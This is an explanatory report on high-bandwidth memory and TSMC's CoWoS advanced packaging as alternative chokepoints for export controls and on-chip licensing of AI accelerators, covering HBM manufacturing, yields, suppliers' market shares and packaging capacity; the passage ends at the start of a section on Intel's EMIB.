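# High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging as alternative chokepoints for AI accelerators

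## How is an AI accelerator assembled, and what makes a production stage a chokepoint?

AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), are chip packages built to train or run AI models. Each package contains several separate pieces of silicon, called dies. One or more logic dies do the calculating, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit next to them. Each stack consists of memory dies on top of a base die, which connects them to the logic. Advanced packaging joins the logic and memory with much denser wiring than an ordinary package has.

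Three firms make nearly all the HBM, and one, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, does most of the packaging. A production stage is a chokepoint if few suppliers control it and chip makers cannot easily avoid it. A government that can direct those suppliers can influence who gets accelerators. The US government already uses export controls this way. Some proposals would go further and require accelerators to carry a licensing mechanism, which is hardware and firmware that stop or slow a chip when it lacks a valid authorisation to run. The factory that makes the logic die is the usual candidate for enforcing this requirement. Whether it could be enforced at the memory or packaging stage instead, or as well, depends first on how the accelerator is assembled.

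### Why the memory sits beside the processor

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token, the logic die has to read the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, from memory. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) explains that the die uses each weight once and then has to fetch it again for the next token, leaving its arithmetic units idle in the meantime.

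The roofline model, a standard formula, shows when memory bandwidth limits a program's speed. Attainable speed is the smaller of P and B × I, where P is the peak rate of arithmetic, B is the memory bandwidth (bytes delivered per second) and I is the number of arithmetic operations the program performs per byte. When I is below P/B, only more bandwidth will make the program run faster, even if the logic die improves.

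A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) gives a bandwidth of 1,638 gigabytes per second for one stack of HBM4, the generation introduced in 2026, and 51 gigabytes per second for a module of DDR5, the ordinary memory of servers. Eight HBM4 stacks, as many as Nvidia's Rubin GPU carries, could deliver the whole model in about 11 milliseconds, which limits generation for a single user to roughly 94 tokens per second. Even with an identical logic die, eight DDR5 modules would need a third of a second, which lowers the limit to about three tokens per second.

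Serving many users at once eases the problem because the die can apply each fetched weight to all of them, but it must still re-read the stored working data for each user's conversation at every step. Training and the first pass over a user's prompt process many tokens in parallel, so arithmetic is often the limit there. The need for HBM is therefore greatest in accelerators that serve models, although the GPUs and TPUs that train them rely on it too. The imbalance has also grown. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

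The HBM4 stack transfers 1,638 gigabytes per second, compared with 51 for the DDR5 module, because it has 2,048 data lines and the module has 64. Each line runs at 6.4 gigabits per second in both products. Ordinary memory connects to the processor across the motherboard, through comparatively narrow channels. To fit the extra lines, packagers put the HBM stacks right next to the logic die on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that carries short, dense wiring between them. Conventional packaging cannot reach the necessary density, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI.

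Moving data farther also takes more energy. Patel and Singh report that fetching 64 bits from memory outside the chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while an arithmetic operation on them takes only a few. These figures are for old 45-nanometre-class silicon, so only their rough ratio matters. Ma and Patterson roughly estimate that HBM4 delivers about ten times as much bandwidth per watt as DDR5.

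### From design to server

Nvidia owns no chip factories. In Nvidia's *Business*, the part of its annual report for fiscal 2026 that describes the company, it names the suppliers that do the physical work. One of its accelerators goes through roughly these steps:

1. **Design.** Nvidia's engineers design the logic die. Google and Amazon design accelerators too, with outside help: Broadcom works on Google's TPUs, and Marvell and Alchip support Amazon's Trainium chips.
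2. **Logic fabrication.** A foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, builds the circuits on a silicon wafer 300 millimetres across. For the leading accelerators this is TSMC, though Nvidia also lists Samsung among its foundries. One wafer gives dozens of usable accelerator dies.
3. **Wafer test and dicing.** Technicians test the wafer and cut it into dies, which takes one to four weeks.
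4. **Memory.** SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM on production lines of their own and sell it as finished stacks.
5. **Packaging.** TSMC places the logic dies and the stacks side by side on the interposer and mounts the whole on a substrate, the base that connects it to a circuit board. TSMC calls this family of processes CoWoS, for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate.
6. **Final assembly and test.** Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble, test and package the final products, which reach data centres as boards, servers or whole racks.

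If packaging fails, the logic die and the memory attached to it both become scrap, which is one reason to test the dies beforehand.

Epoch AI estimates that foundries fabricate the logic dies roughly 16 weeks before an accelerator ships and that CoWoS packaging takes place roughly 8 weeks before. The designer has to obtain the HBM before packaging can start. The 16-week figure is imprecise, since Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its component data uses 10 weeks, counted from when the foundry completes the wafer, and its *FAQ* for the same data gives 12. All three sources put packaging at 8 weeks.

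A finished logic die therefore spends between two weeks and two months unable to work as an accelerator. This delay matters for enforcement because a new requirement at the foundry would not cover dies already made, while one at the packaging line could still cover those waiting to be packaged. The order of assembly also determines what each company can observe. A memory maker knows who bought a stack, but the packager is the first company to have both the logic die and the memory.

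### Export licences and operating licences

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the main US rules on exports of commercial technology, the Export Administration Regulations. Its Commerce Control List describes controlled goods, software and technology in numbered entries. Entry 3A090, for instance, covers certain high-performance chips and, since December 2024, certain HBM. Items under BIS authority that are not on the list are labeled EAR99.

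An item can be under the authority of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) without needing an export licence. Under the bureau's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, an exporter needs a licence only if another provision of the regulations requires one. Depending on the provision, the requirement can be based on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

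The United States can control foreign-made goods, such as a memory stack from South Korea or an accelerator from Taiwan, even if they never pass through the United States. It does so through what BIS calls foreign direct product rules. These rules can cover an item if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is itself such a product. Each rule also sets conditions on the type of item and on its destination or user. The rule for advanced computing chips, as in force in April 2026, covers destinations worldwide. A separate rule covers foreign-made goods that contain more than a set share of controlled US content, usually 25 per cent by value.

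The equipment route is very broad in practice, because US tools are so common in chip factories. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes that the production of any integrated circuit involved at least one qualifying US tool. It also counts assembly, testing and packaging as part of production. Both statements come from a rule on chip-making equipment, so they do not settle what BIS could demand of a company that packages accelerators, but they suggest that BIS may consider packaging within its reach.

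The word "licence" has two meanings in this field, and the difference between them is essential to what follows.

An *export licence* is a government's permission to ship a controlled item to a given buyer or country. In February 2026, Nvidia received one to ship small quantities of its H200 accelerator to specific customers in China, on condition that the chips first be inspected in the United States. A licence governs the transaction and does not change how the accelerator works, so after delivery it will run as well for a smuggler as for the approved customer. The government can then penalise the people involved, if it can find them.

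An *operating licence* is a cryptographic authorisation that a chip must receive, and periodically renew, to keep running. If the owner breaks the terms, or an unauthorised party obtains the chip, the issuer can decline to renew the licence, and the chip then stops or slows down. This works only if the chip has a licensing mechanism that its owner cannot remove or bypass, and somebody has to make sure that the manufacturer built one in.

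The December 2024 BIS export-control rule covers software keys that unlock hardware or renew the right to use it. BIS classifies such a key under the software entry corresponding to the hardware. A key that unlocked a controlled accelerator would presumably fall under these provisions, so sending an operating licence abroad could itself require an export licence. BIS gave keys for chip-design software as an example. The provisions do not require anyone to build a lock into a chip.

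A government could link export controls and operating licences more deliberately by granting export licences for HBM stacks or accelerators only if the finished accelerator has a licensing mechanism. Export controls would then make the mechanism a legal requirement, and the operating licence would continue to work after the sale.

### Four tests of a chokepoint

How well a production stage would serve as a chokepoint depends on how many suppliers it has, whether it has an easy substitute, what share of its output goes to AI, and whether anyone can count and check that output.

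A production stage is easier to use as a chokepoint when it has few suppliers. Inspectors can watch three companies more closely than three hundred, and a buyer refused by all three has no other source. According to AI Frontiers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron account for 97 per cent of HBM wafer production. The suppliers' nationalities also matter. SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, Micron is American and TSMC is Taiwanese, so a requirement at these stages would need either the cooperation of other governments or US rules that apply abroad.

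Concentration in a production stage matters little if chip makers can design around that stage. Two US companies, Cerebras and Groq, tried to do without HBM by filling very large chips with SRAM, a fast memory built into the logic die itself. According to Ma and Patterson, language models soon outgrew that memory and both companies had to add external DRAM. An accelerator can still run with ordinary memory, but it runs more slowly, and how much more slowly depends on the task. The strength of a chokepoint therefore depends on how much performance a chip maker loses by avoiding the stage, and whether a determined one would accept that loss.

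A production stage makes a better chokepoint if its output goes mainly to AI, because a requirement imposed on a stage that also supplies phones and laptops has to separate the accelerators from everything else. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest US designers of accelerators (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took about 90 per cent of the world's HBM by value in 2025 and about 87 per cent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. They took only about 10 per cent of its advanced logic capacity. This is the clearest advantage of memory and packaging over logic fabrication, but it is easy to overrate, because a foundry knows whose design it is manufacturing and could apply a rule to accelerators without affecting its phone customers.

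A production stage is easier to use as a chokepoint if its output can be counted and checked. HBM stacks are discrete, and each accelerator model uses a known number of them. A Rubin GPU carries eight, so 8,000 stacks are enough for at most 1,000 GPUs. Outsiders currently cannot do this calculation with much confidence. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, and memory makers do not consistently report HBM revenue separately, so Epoch AI has to work from analysts' estimates. A regulator with the power to demand production records could do it more reliably.

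Counting accelerators is easier than checking whether they have a licensing mechanism. The same memory stack fits accelerators with or without the mechanism, so a perfect count of stacks would put an upper limit on the number of accelerators but wouldn't show which ones have it. A packager handles the logic die, but if the mechanism consists of circuits within that die, the packager would still have to verify that the circuits are there and that they work.

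Scarcity is not one of the four tests, because a shortage can ease while one company still controls the supply, as happened with packaging. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers took 98 per cent of CoWoS supply in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 per cent in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC expanded capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 66,000 a year later, and the designers' share fell to between 83 and 86 per cent for the rest of 2025. The shortage had eased, but TSMC still controlled essentially all of the capacity. HBM became the tighter constraint during 2025, and in May 2026 Epoch AI expected the HBM shortage to last through 2027.

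A supplier that has sold out loses almost nothing by turning away a customer whose chips fail to comply, because another buyer will take the goods. If the supplier has idle capacity, the same refusal costs it revenue. Enforcement through memory makers would therefore cost them least during a shortage, and a policy designed then might meet more resistance from them once supply caught up.

Logic fabrication is a straightforward choice of chokepoint because every accelerator needs a logic die, TSMC has roughly 90 per cent of the world's capacity for the most advanced ones, and the die is the natural place for circuits that can stop a chip from calculating. But a requirement on TSMC binds only TSMC's customers. A foundry beyond the reach of US rules could produce logic dies with no licensing mechanism. Those dies would still need fast memory beside them and a company to join the two. Huawei,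 China's leading designer of accelerators, has depended mainly on HBM that it stockpiled from Samsung. If memory makers and packagers could withhold their products and services from any accelerator without a licensing mechanism, they might cover the accelerators that a requirement on TSMC misses. This would work only if they could identify those accelerators and the accelerators' makers had no other source.

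## Who makes high-bandwidth memory, and why is it hard to make?

HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory of servers, laptops and phones. The three companies that make nearly all HBM are also the three largest DRAM makers. The market research firm TrendForce estimates that Samsung had 37.8 per cent of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix 28.7 and Micron 20.6 (Park 2026, *Third-Quarter DRAM Revenue Up 24.5%*). Most of the rest went to CXMT, a Chinese company that is trying to enter the HBM market. A newcomer would have to make good DRAM first and then learn to stack it.

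### From memory wafer to finished stack

An HBM maker starts with a DRAM wafer and adds through-silicon vias (TSVs), vertical metal-filled holes that carry signals and power through a die to the one above. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025), a SemiAnalysis report, describes the extra steps. Etching tools cut the holes, and deposition and plating tools fill them. The maker plates tiny metal bumps onto the wafer, attaches it temporarily to a carrier wafer for support and grinds down the back until the ends of the vias are exposed. The maker then adds contacts to the back. Every die in a stack needs vias except the top one.

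The vias take up room that could hold memory. SK Hynix's HBM3 stores 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, compared with 0.296 for its DDR4, an ordinary server memory. A factory that switches wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM therefore gets only a little over half as many bits from them.

The grinding leaves the dies so thin that they warp and break easily. *Anisotropic thermal conductivity of high bandwidth memory* (2023) reports that most of the memory dies in HBM2 stacks from a retail graphics card were about 75 micrometres thick. TrendForce's *Breaking the Memory Wall* (2025) puts the usual range at 30 to 50 micrometres, less than the thickness of a sheet of paper.

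Makers keep thinning the memory dies because the height of the stack is limited. The stack has to sit level with the logic die next to it, and JEDEC, the industry body that writes memory standards, sets the maximum height. For HBM4, JEDEC raised it from 720 to 775 micrometres, the thickness of a standard silicon wafer. Sixteen memory dies of 50 micrometres each would total 800, without counting the base die or the gaps between layers. Going above 775 would probably require thicker logic wafers, which current equipment cannot handle.

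Next the maker cuts the wafer into dies and stacks them on the base die. *Machine-learning based methodologies for 3d x-ray measurement, characterization and optimization* (2021) describes a laboratory version in which the bumps were 20 micrometres across and spaced 40 micrometres centre to centre. The researchers pressed the dies together with heat, then checked for voids, misaligned bumps and solder that had not wetted its pad. They used an X-ray microscope, which can show these faults without destroying the stack.

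Memory makers test dies before stacking them, then test the stack. HBM4 takes more than six months to make, from DRAM wafer to final packaging, according to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Reportedly Tapped as NVIDIA Rubin HBM4 Suppliers* (2026). A government could stop sales of finished stacks at once, but if it required a change to the memory dies, stacks with the new dies would not ship for at least six months.

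### How the makers join the layers

SK Hynix bonds the dies in a stack using mass reflow molded underfill (MR-MUF). A machine places the dies, heat melts the bumps of the whole stack at once, and a liquid molding compound then fills the gaps. Samsung and Micron use thermal compression with non-conductive film (TC-NCF), in which a tool presses and heats each layer in turn, with a film between the dies.

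MR-MUF is faster than TC-NCF because it forms all the joints in one batch. Its filling material, which SK Hynix developed with the Japanese supplier NAMICS, also conducts heat about twice as well as the film in TC-NCF, according to TrendForce. Heat is a serious problem in a tall stack because DRAM tolerates it badly. TC-NCF has the advantage of holding warped dies flat with pressure, but that pressure can damage bumps.

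Hybrid bonding would eliminate the bumps by pressing two very flat surfaces together so that their insulating materials bond directly and their copper contacts fuse. This saves height, leaving room for more layers. *Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding* (2026) describes why the process is difficult: small voids form at the interface and along the die edges, extra layers make the edges more likely to separate, and die thickness and alignment affect each other, so engineers have to control both together.

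HBM makers have been putting off hybrid bonding for years. They considered it for HBM4, but JEDEC allowed an extra 55 micrometres of height, which made it possible to stack 16 layers with bumps. TrendForce reported in 2025 that the major makers planned to adopt hybrid bonding for 20-layer HBM5. At an industry conference in August 2026, SK Hynix was still presenting it as part of the solution to heat and limited height, according to Fireside Alpha, an investment newsletter. A newcomer can therefore still make current generations of HBM with bumps.

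### Generations from HBM2 to HBM4

Each generation has added bandwidth. Before HBM4, most of the gain came from faster data lines, and HBM4 then doubled the number of lines. The HBM2 figures below come from two JEDEC announcements reprinted by TechPowerUp, one for the original standard and one for its revision. The HBM4 figures are the standard's limits as reported in James (2025). The other rows show typical values.

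| Generation | From | Memory layers | Capacity per stack | Data lines | Bandwidth per stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 2016 | 4 or 8 | up to 8 GB | 1,024 | 256 GB/s |
| HBM2, revised | 2018 | up to 12 | up to 24 GB | 1,024 | 307 GB/s |
| HBM2E | 2020 | 4 or 8 | 8–16 GB | 1,024 | about 460 GB/s |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 8 or 12 | 16–24 GB | 1,024 | 819 GB/s |
| HBM3E | 2024 | 8 or 12 | 24–36 GB | 1,024 | about 1,200 GB/s |
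| HBM4 | 2026 | 4, 8, 12 or 16 | up to 64 GB | 2,048 | 2,048 GB/s |

The HBM4 figure is higher than the 1,638 gigabytes per second in the previous section, which assumes 6.4 gigabits per second on each line. Wccftech's *JEDEC Moving Towards HBM4 Spec Finalization* gives that speed for the preliminary specification. The final standard allows 8 gigabits per second, and Nvidia asked its suppliers for more than 10, which gives at least 2,560 gigabytes per second from each stack.

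A stack's capacity depends on how many dies it has and how dense they are, not on the data lines, so a shorter stack can hold less than a taller one but be just as fast.

### Why taller stacks fail more often

A stack of memory dies works only if every bond succeeds, including the one to the base die. If each memory die bonds correctly with probability p, a stack of n dies works with probability pⁿ. At 99 per cent per layer, about 89 per cent of 12-layer stacks and 85 per cent of 16-layer stacks work. At 95 per cent, the figures fall to about 54 and 44 per cent.

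This calculation is only illustrative. It leaves out repair, such as switching to built-in spare circuits, and it assumes that every die worked before stacking, whereas testing catches many bad dies but not all. It may also overestimate how many tall stacks work. Patel and colleagues, who use the same formula, point out that small faults add up, so a slight tilt that is harmless after a few layers can ruin the stack after twelve.

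Testing dies before stacking them greatly increases the share of stacks that work. Suppose 90 per cent of the dies on each wafer work. If a maker bonded twelve whole wafers together without choosing among the dies, only about 28 per cent of the resulting columns would contain twelve good ones, even with perfect bonding. According to *YAP+* (2025), a yield model for hybrid bonding, bonding whole wafers is efficient and gives better alignment but is more vulnerable to defects in either wafer, while placing dies one at a time lets the maker use only good ones.

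Patel and colleagues think that making the DRAM dies and their vias is a bigger source of loss than bonding, partly because the vias have to deliver enough power to the top of the stack. SK Hynix increased the number of power vias almost sixfold in its HBM3E for this reason. Each maker keeps its via layout secret, so a newcomer cannot simply copy it.

Shorter stacks yield more working stacks from the same number of dies, because each stack is more likely to work and uses fewer dies. With 12,000 tested memory dies, a maker can attempt 1,000 stacks of 12 layers or 1,500 of 8. If each layer has a 95 per cent success rate, about 540 of the 12-layer stacks or 995 of the 8-layer stacks will work.

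Nvidia appears to be making this trade. *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight* (Sherri Wang, 2026) reports that the company has asked Samsung and SK Hynix for a larger share of 8-layer HBM4 for its Rubin accelerators, and gives heat, packaging yields and tight supply as the reasons. A Rubin GPU with eight 12-layer stacks has 288 gigabytes of memory. With eight 8-layer stacks of the same dies, it would have 192 gigabytes at the same nominal bandwidth.

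Rubin Ultra, due in the second half of 2027, may also have less memory than planned. Nvidia had announced up to a terabyte per GPU, but *Nvidia Adjusts Specifications as HBM Runs Short* (Kwon, 2026) relays a report that Nvidia has tested samples with as little as 192 gigabytes. The reasons include fears of a shortage and doubts about the yield of 12-layer HBM4E, the next version of the memory.

### Who makes the base die

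Until HBM4, memory makers built the base die with a DRAM process. *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026) describes the change to a logic process, the kind foundries use for processors. The new process makes room for 2,048 data lines and extra circuits.

SK Hynix uses TSMC for its HBM4 base dies, while Samsung, which has a foundry business, makes its own. Micron kept the HBM4 base die in-house but is turning to TSMC for HBM4E. TrendForce names two TSMC processes for this work, the 12-nanometre-class N12FFC+ and the more advanced N5.

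Memory is not fully independent of logic fabrication, because TSMC makes the base dies for SK Hynix's HBM4. If TSMC stopped work, or a government told it to refuse certain orders, this memory would be affected along with the logic dies of most accelerators. A regulator might welcome the overlap because it gives TSMC influence over a second component, but it also makes memory a weaker backup if control over TSMC fails. Samsung and Micron make their own HBM4 base dies, though Micron will depend on TSMC for them from HBM4E onwards.

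The base die would be a smaller obstacle for a newcomer than the stacking. TSMC's N12FFC+ process is well behind those it uses for leading logic dies, and several other foundries, including SMIC in China, have processes broadly similar to N12FFC+. Older generations of HBM do not need a logic process.

Later base dies will probably do more. iTiger's *Custom Architectures and Vertical Stacking Take Center Stage as HBM Evolution Accelerates* reports that Samsung plans to move the memory controller, which schedules reads and writes, from the processor into the base die. Samsung estimates that this would free 5 to 10 per cent of the processor's area. Nvidia wants a custom memory called NVHBM for Rubin Ultra, and Shaik (2026), in *Samsung has an advantage over its rivals to supply NVHBM chips*, thinks Samsung is well placed to supply it. If stacks are made for one designer's accelerators, memory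 makers will more easily know where each stack is going. A logic base die could in principle hold security functions too.

### Market shares, plants and Nvidia's orders

SK Hynix had 50 per cent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 per cent and Micron 18 per cent, according to the research firm Counterpoint (Jie, 2026, *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*). The shares add up to 101 per cent because of rounding. Samsung had only 21 per cent in the previous quarter.

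Samsung may since have taken the lead. *Samsung Expected to Overtake SK Hynix in Third-Quarter HBM Revenue* (Kwon, 2026) reports that the investment firm Bernstein estimates third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix. Bernstein based its estimate on South Korean export statistics, which makes it weaker evidence than company accounts. Counterpoint also expects Samsung to be the largest supplier in 2027. For a chokepoint, the ranking matters less than the fact that the same three companies have held the top places throughout.

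Bernstein could make its estimate because the export data are broken down by region, and Samsung packages its HBM in South Chungcheong province while SK Hynix produces its HBM in North Chungcheong and Gyeonggi. A government with access to customs records could make a similar estimate from better data. The export data also show that 22 per cent of South Korea's HBM exports went to Malaysia in September 2026, so not every stack goes straight to TSMC's packaging lines in Taiwan. Micron is based in Boise, Idaho, but makes most of its advanced DRAM in Taiwan and Japan. Rules for the three companies would therefore involve plants in at least South Korea, Taiwan and Japan.

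HBM4 has been difficult even for experienced makers, as Nvidia's choice of suppliers for Rubin shows. In March 2026, TechBriefly's *Nvidia taps Korean duo for flagship Vera Rubin AI memory* (2026) reported that Micron was out of the flagship product, which analysts attributed to trouble meeting Nvidia's speed and heat requirements, particularly in the base die. By June, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had confirmed SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron as suppliers. Industry estimates in The Investor (2026) put SK Hynix's share of the volume at 60 to 70 per cent and Samsung's at 25 to 30, with Micron supplying the rest.

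Those estimates may already be out of date. TrendForce found in June that signalling problems had delayed customers' approval of SK Hynix's HBM4 and pushed volume production into the third quarter. The company moved some capacity to ordinary DRAM in the meantime.

In mid-November, *Talk of a "Double Bottleneck" in Nvidia's Rubin Supply Chain* (Lee, 2026) described reports that mass shipments of Rubin would slip into 2027, with HBM supply among the suspected causes. But on December 1, Nvidia announced that it was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month. Each rack has 72 GPUs, and each GPU uses eight stacks of HBM4, so *Nvidia's Vera Rubin Ships at a Furious Pace* (Park, 2026) calculates that 1,000 racks a month require 576,000 stacks.

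### Sold-out capacity and expansion

Buyers now commit to memory purchases years ahead. SK Hynix has long-term agreements with 14 major customers and earned an operating margin of 80 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand* (Hsiao, 2026). It plans to double its memory capacity over five years. But Counterpoint forecasts that most of the industry's major new factories will not start production until 2028 (iFeng, *Global DRAM Revenue Surges 369% Year on Year*, 2026), so supply is likely to stay tight until then.

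Ordinary DRAM competes with HBM for the same factories. HBM revenue nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but revenue from DDR memory grew by 500 per cent, mainly because prices rose. A memory maker could therefore still lose little money by refusing an HBM customer even after HBM becomes plentiful, because it could use the wafers for server memory as long as the wider DRAM shortage lasts.

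### How long a new entrant would need

In December 2024, Ray Wang's *Export Controls and HBM* put CXMT six to eight years behind the leaders, because it had only just begun mass-producing HBM2, which Samsung had started doing in 2016. In February 2026, AI Frontiers put the gap at three to four years for the HBM3 that CXMT was developing. The estimates concern different generations of HBM, so they can't establish how much CXMT's lag shrank between them, but they do suggest that a DRAM maker can skip steps that the pioneers had to take.

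Micron never offered standard HBM3 but became competitive again with HBM3E. Samsung's history is less encouraging for newcomers. It disbanded its HBM team in 2019 because it saw little market for the product. Although it remained one of the world's largest DRAM makers throughout, it was still struggling to meet Nvidia's requirements at the end of 2024 and regained its position in HBM only in 2026.

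An established DRAM maker with unrestricted access to equipment could probably sell usable HBM within three to five years, though it would be at least a generation behind by then. A company that doesn't already make DRAM would need closer to ten years. Few candidates have the DRAM business they would need. Nanya, the largest Taiwanese DRAM maker, had revenue of $4.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with Samsung's $72.8 billion.

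Equipment is a large part of the difficulty. The tools for making vias are the main bottleneck when a factory converts from ordinary DRAM, and stacking requires bonders that place dies to within a few micrometres or less. Hanmi, a South Korean company, had a near-monopoly on these bonders. Patel and colleagues report that after SK Hynix ordered some from a rival, Hanmi withdrew its service teams from SK Hynix's factories in April 2025. They judged that within months, perhaps weeks, SK Hynix would have been unable to ship its main products. SK Hynix soon placed another order with Hanmi. Other toolmakers are catching up, but a new memory maker under export controls would be just as dependent on its suppliers and have far less bargaining power.

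Memory makers also need their customers' approval. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* argues that a place on Nvidia's list of certified suppliers now matters more to a memory maker than extra capacity, and that a company that misses one generation usually has to wait for the next. The need for approval protects the three incumbents in the open market, but it would do little to stop a company that sold only to a domestic accelerator designer with no other source of memory.

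A government that had lost access to imported HBM could accept older, slower memory and a great deal of waste. A newcomer with a yield of only 95 per cent per layer would still get about two working 8-layer stacks from every three attempts. Losing a third of its stacks could be ruinous for a company competing with SK Hynix, but the government might be willing to cover the loss.

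## Who does advanced packaging, and could others take over the work?

TSMC dominates advanced packaging, but the basic technique behind CoWoS is more than a decade old and several other companies use it. TSMC's lead comes from its scale and its ability to make very large packages with few failures.

### Why an ordinary package cannot carry the wiring

An ordinary processor sits on a substrate made of resin and copper layers. Substrate makers typically produce wires and gaps about 10 micrometres wide, so about 50 wires fit in a millimetre. The side of an HBM4 stack that faces the logic die is about 11 millimetres long, so one substrate layer could carry roughly 550 of the stack's 2,048 data lines. The data lines alone would need four layers, and command signals and the grounded wires that limit interference would need more space. The holes that connect the layers are wider than the wires and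 block many of the remaining routes.

Chip-making tools can produce much finer wires on silicon. With wires and gaps one micrometre wide, a single layer has room for about 5,500 wires along the same edge. The solder joints can also be closer together, at about 40 to 55 micrometres apart on a silicon interposer, compared with usually more than 100 under an ordinary chip.

### How CoWoS works

In the original version of CoWoS, the work goes roughly as follows:

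1. TSMC etches holes partway through a blank silicon wafer, fills them with copper and builds layers of wiring on top. This wafer will become the interposers.
2. Machines place tested logic dies and HBM stacks on the wafer, and heat melts the small solder bumps underneath them. This is the "chip-on-wafer" step.
3. A liquid filler flows around the joints and hardens, and a molding compound surrounds the dies.
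4. Machines grind the back of the wafer until the copper-filled holes are exposed, then add larger bumps.
5. Machines cut the wafer into modules and solder each one to a substrate. This is the "on-substrate" step. A stiffener or lid keeps the package flat, and testing follows.

TSMC often passes the on-substrate step to other companies. The chip-on-wafer step is harder to pass on because it needs the finest joints.

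CoWoS has three main variants, which differ in what the interposer is made of. CoWoS-S uses a single piece of silicon, as in the steps above. It has dense wiring throughout but is hard to enlarge. A lithography tool can expose at most 858 square millimetres at once (one reticle), so a larger interposer needs several exposures that line up exactly. A large, thin sheet of silicon is also fragile.

CoWoS-L puts small silicon bridges only where neighbouring dies need dense wiring. The rest of the interposer is molding compound and coarser copper wiring. Nvidia adopted this variant for its Blackwell GPUs. TrendForce expects CoWoS-L to remain the mainstream package for AI chips through 2028, according to a forecast I-Connect007 carried in September 2026.

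CoWoS-R uses an interposer made of thin layers of polymer and copper, with no silicon. It costs less, and it flexes a little, which relieves stress when the package heats up. Its wires are about two micrometres wide, so it needs more layers to fit the same number of connections.

Packages are growing quickly. Zhang's *TSMC Earnings Call* reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October 2026 that the company was mass-producing five-reticle packages and that he believed no other company could do so. TSMC is developing 9- and 14-reticle versions. About a dozen five-reticle interposers fit on a wafer.

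### How much TSMC can package

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so all the figures in this table are outside estimates or press reports. Those for the end of 2026 and later are forecasts.

| Date | Wafers a month | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Analysts' estimates |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Supply-chain estimate |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Estimates by analysts and equipment makers |
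| End of 2026 | about 130,000 | Equipment makers; analysts range from 120,000 to 140,000 |
| 2027 | at least 200,000 | Equipment makers |
| 2028 | 260,000 | Press report of TSMC's plans |

The 2024 range comes from TechPowerUp. For 2026, TechNews' *Mizuho Securities Raises Its Estimates of TSMC's Capacity* (2026) reports that Mizuho raised its estimate from 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month. East Money's *TSMC Reportedly Targets at Least 200,000 CoWoS Wafers a Month in 2027* (2026) reports the figures from the equipment makers, who regard 200,000 as a low target. Some in the market hope for 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of 2027. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives 260,000 as the plan for 2028.

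In May 2026 TSMC forecast that its CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80 per cent a year from 2022 to 2027, according to TrendForce. Five years of growth at 80 per cent multiplies capacity by about 19, so 200,000 wafers in 2027 would imply about 10,600 in 2022, which is plausible given the estimates for the end of 2023. The outside figures are therefore consistent with TSMC's forecast, although a growth rate is not enough to confirm the absolute level.

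Forecasts of TSMC's CoWoS capacity have tended to be too low. In August 2024, Chen and Shen reported an industry forecast of 70,000 to 80,000 wafers for 2026 in *TSMC to see CoWoS production capacity reach 60,000 wafers in 2025*. By December, TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) put the figure at 90,000 for the end of 2026. The current estimate is over 40 per cent higher than TrendForce's.

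Customers still want more advanced packaging than TSMC can supply. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei told analysts that packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* also suggests a shortage. But the shortage may be easing. In June, TrendForce relayed investors' estimates that the gap between supply and demand would narrow from about 20 per cent to 10 per cent by the end of 2026.

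*TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia and Apple have the largest claims on TSMC's advanced manufacturing and packaging capacity combined. Apple's position mainly reflects its phone and computer processors, so a better guide to CoWoS alone is the share held by the four largest US chip designers, which Epoch AI puts at about 87 per cent in 2025.

### Intel and Samsung

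Intel's alternative is the embedded multi-die interconnect bridge (EMIB). Like CoWoS-L, it uses small pieces of silicon to connect neighbouring dies, but Intel embeds them directly in the substrate, without an interposer. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridge, which help deliver power to the dies above.

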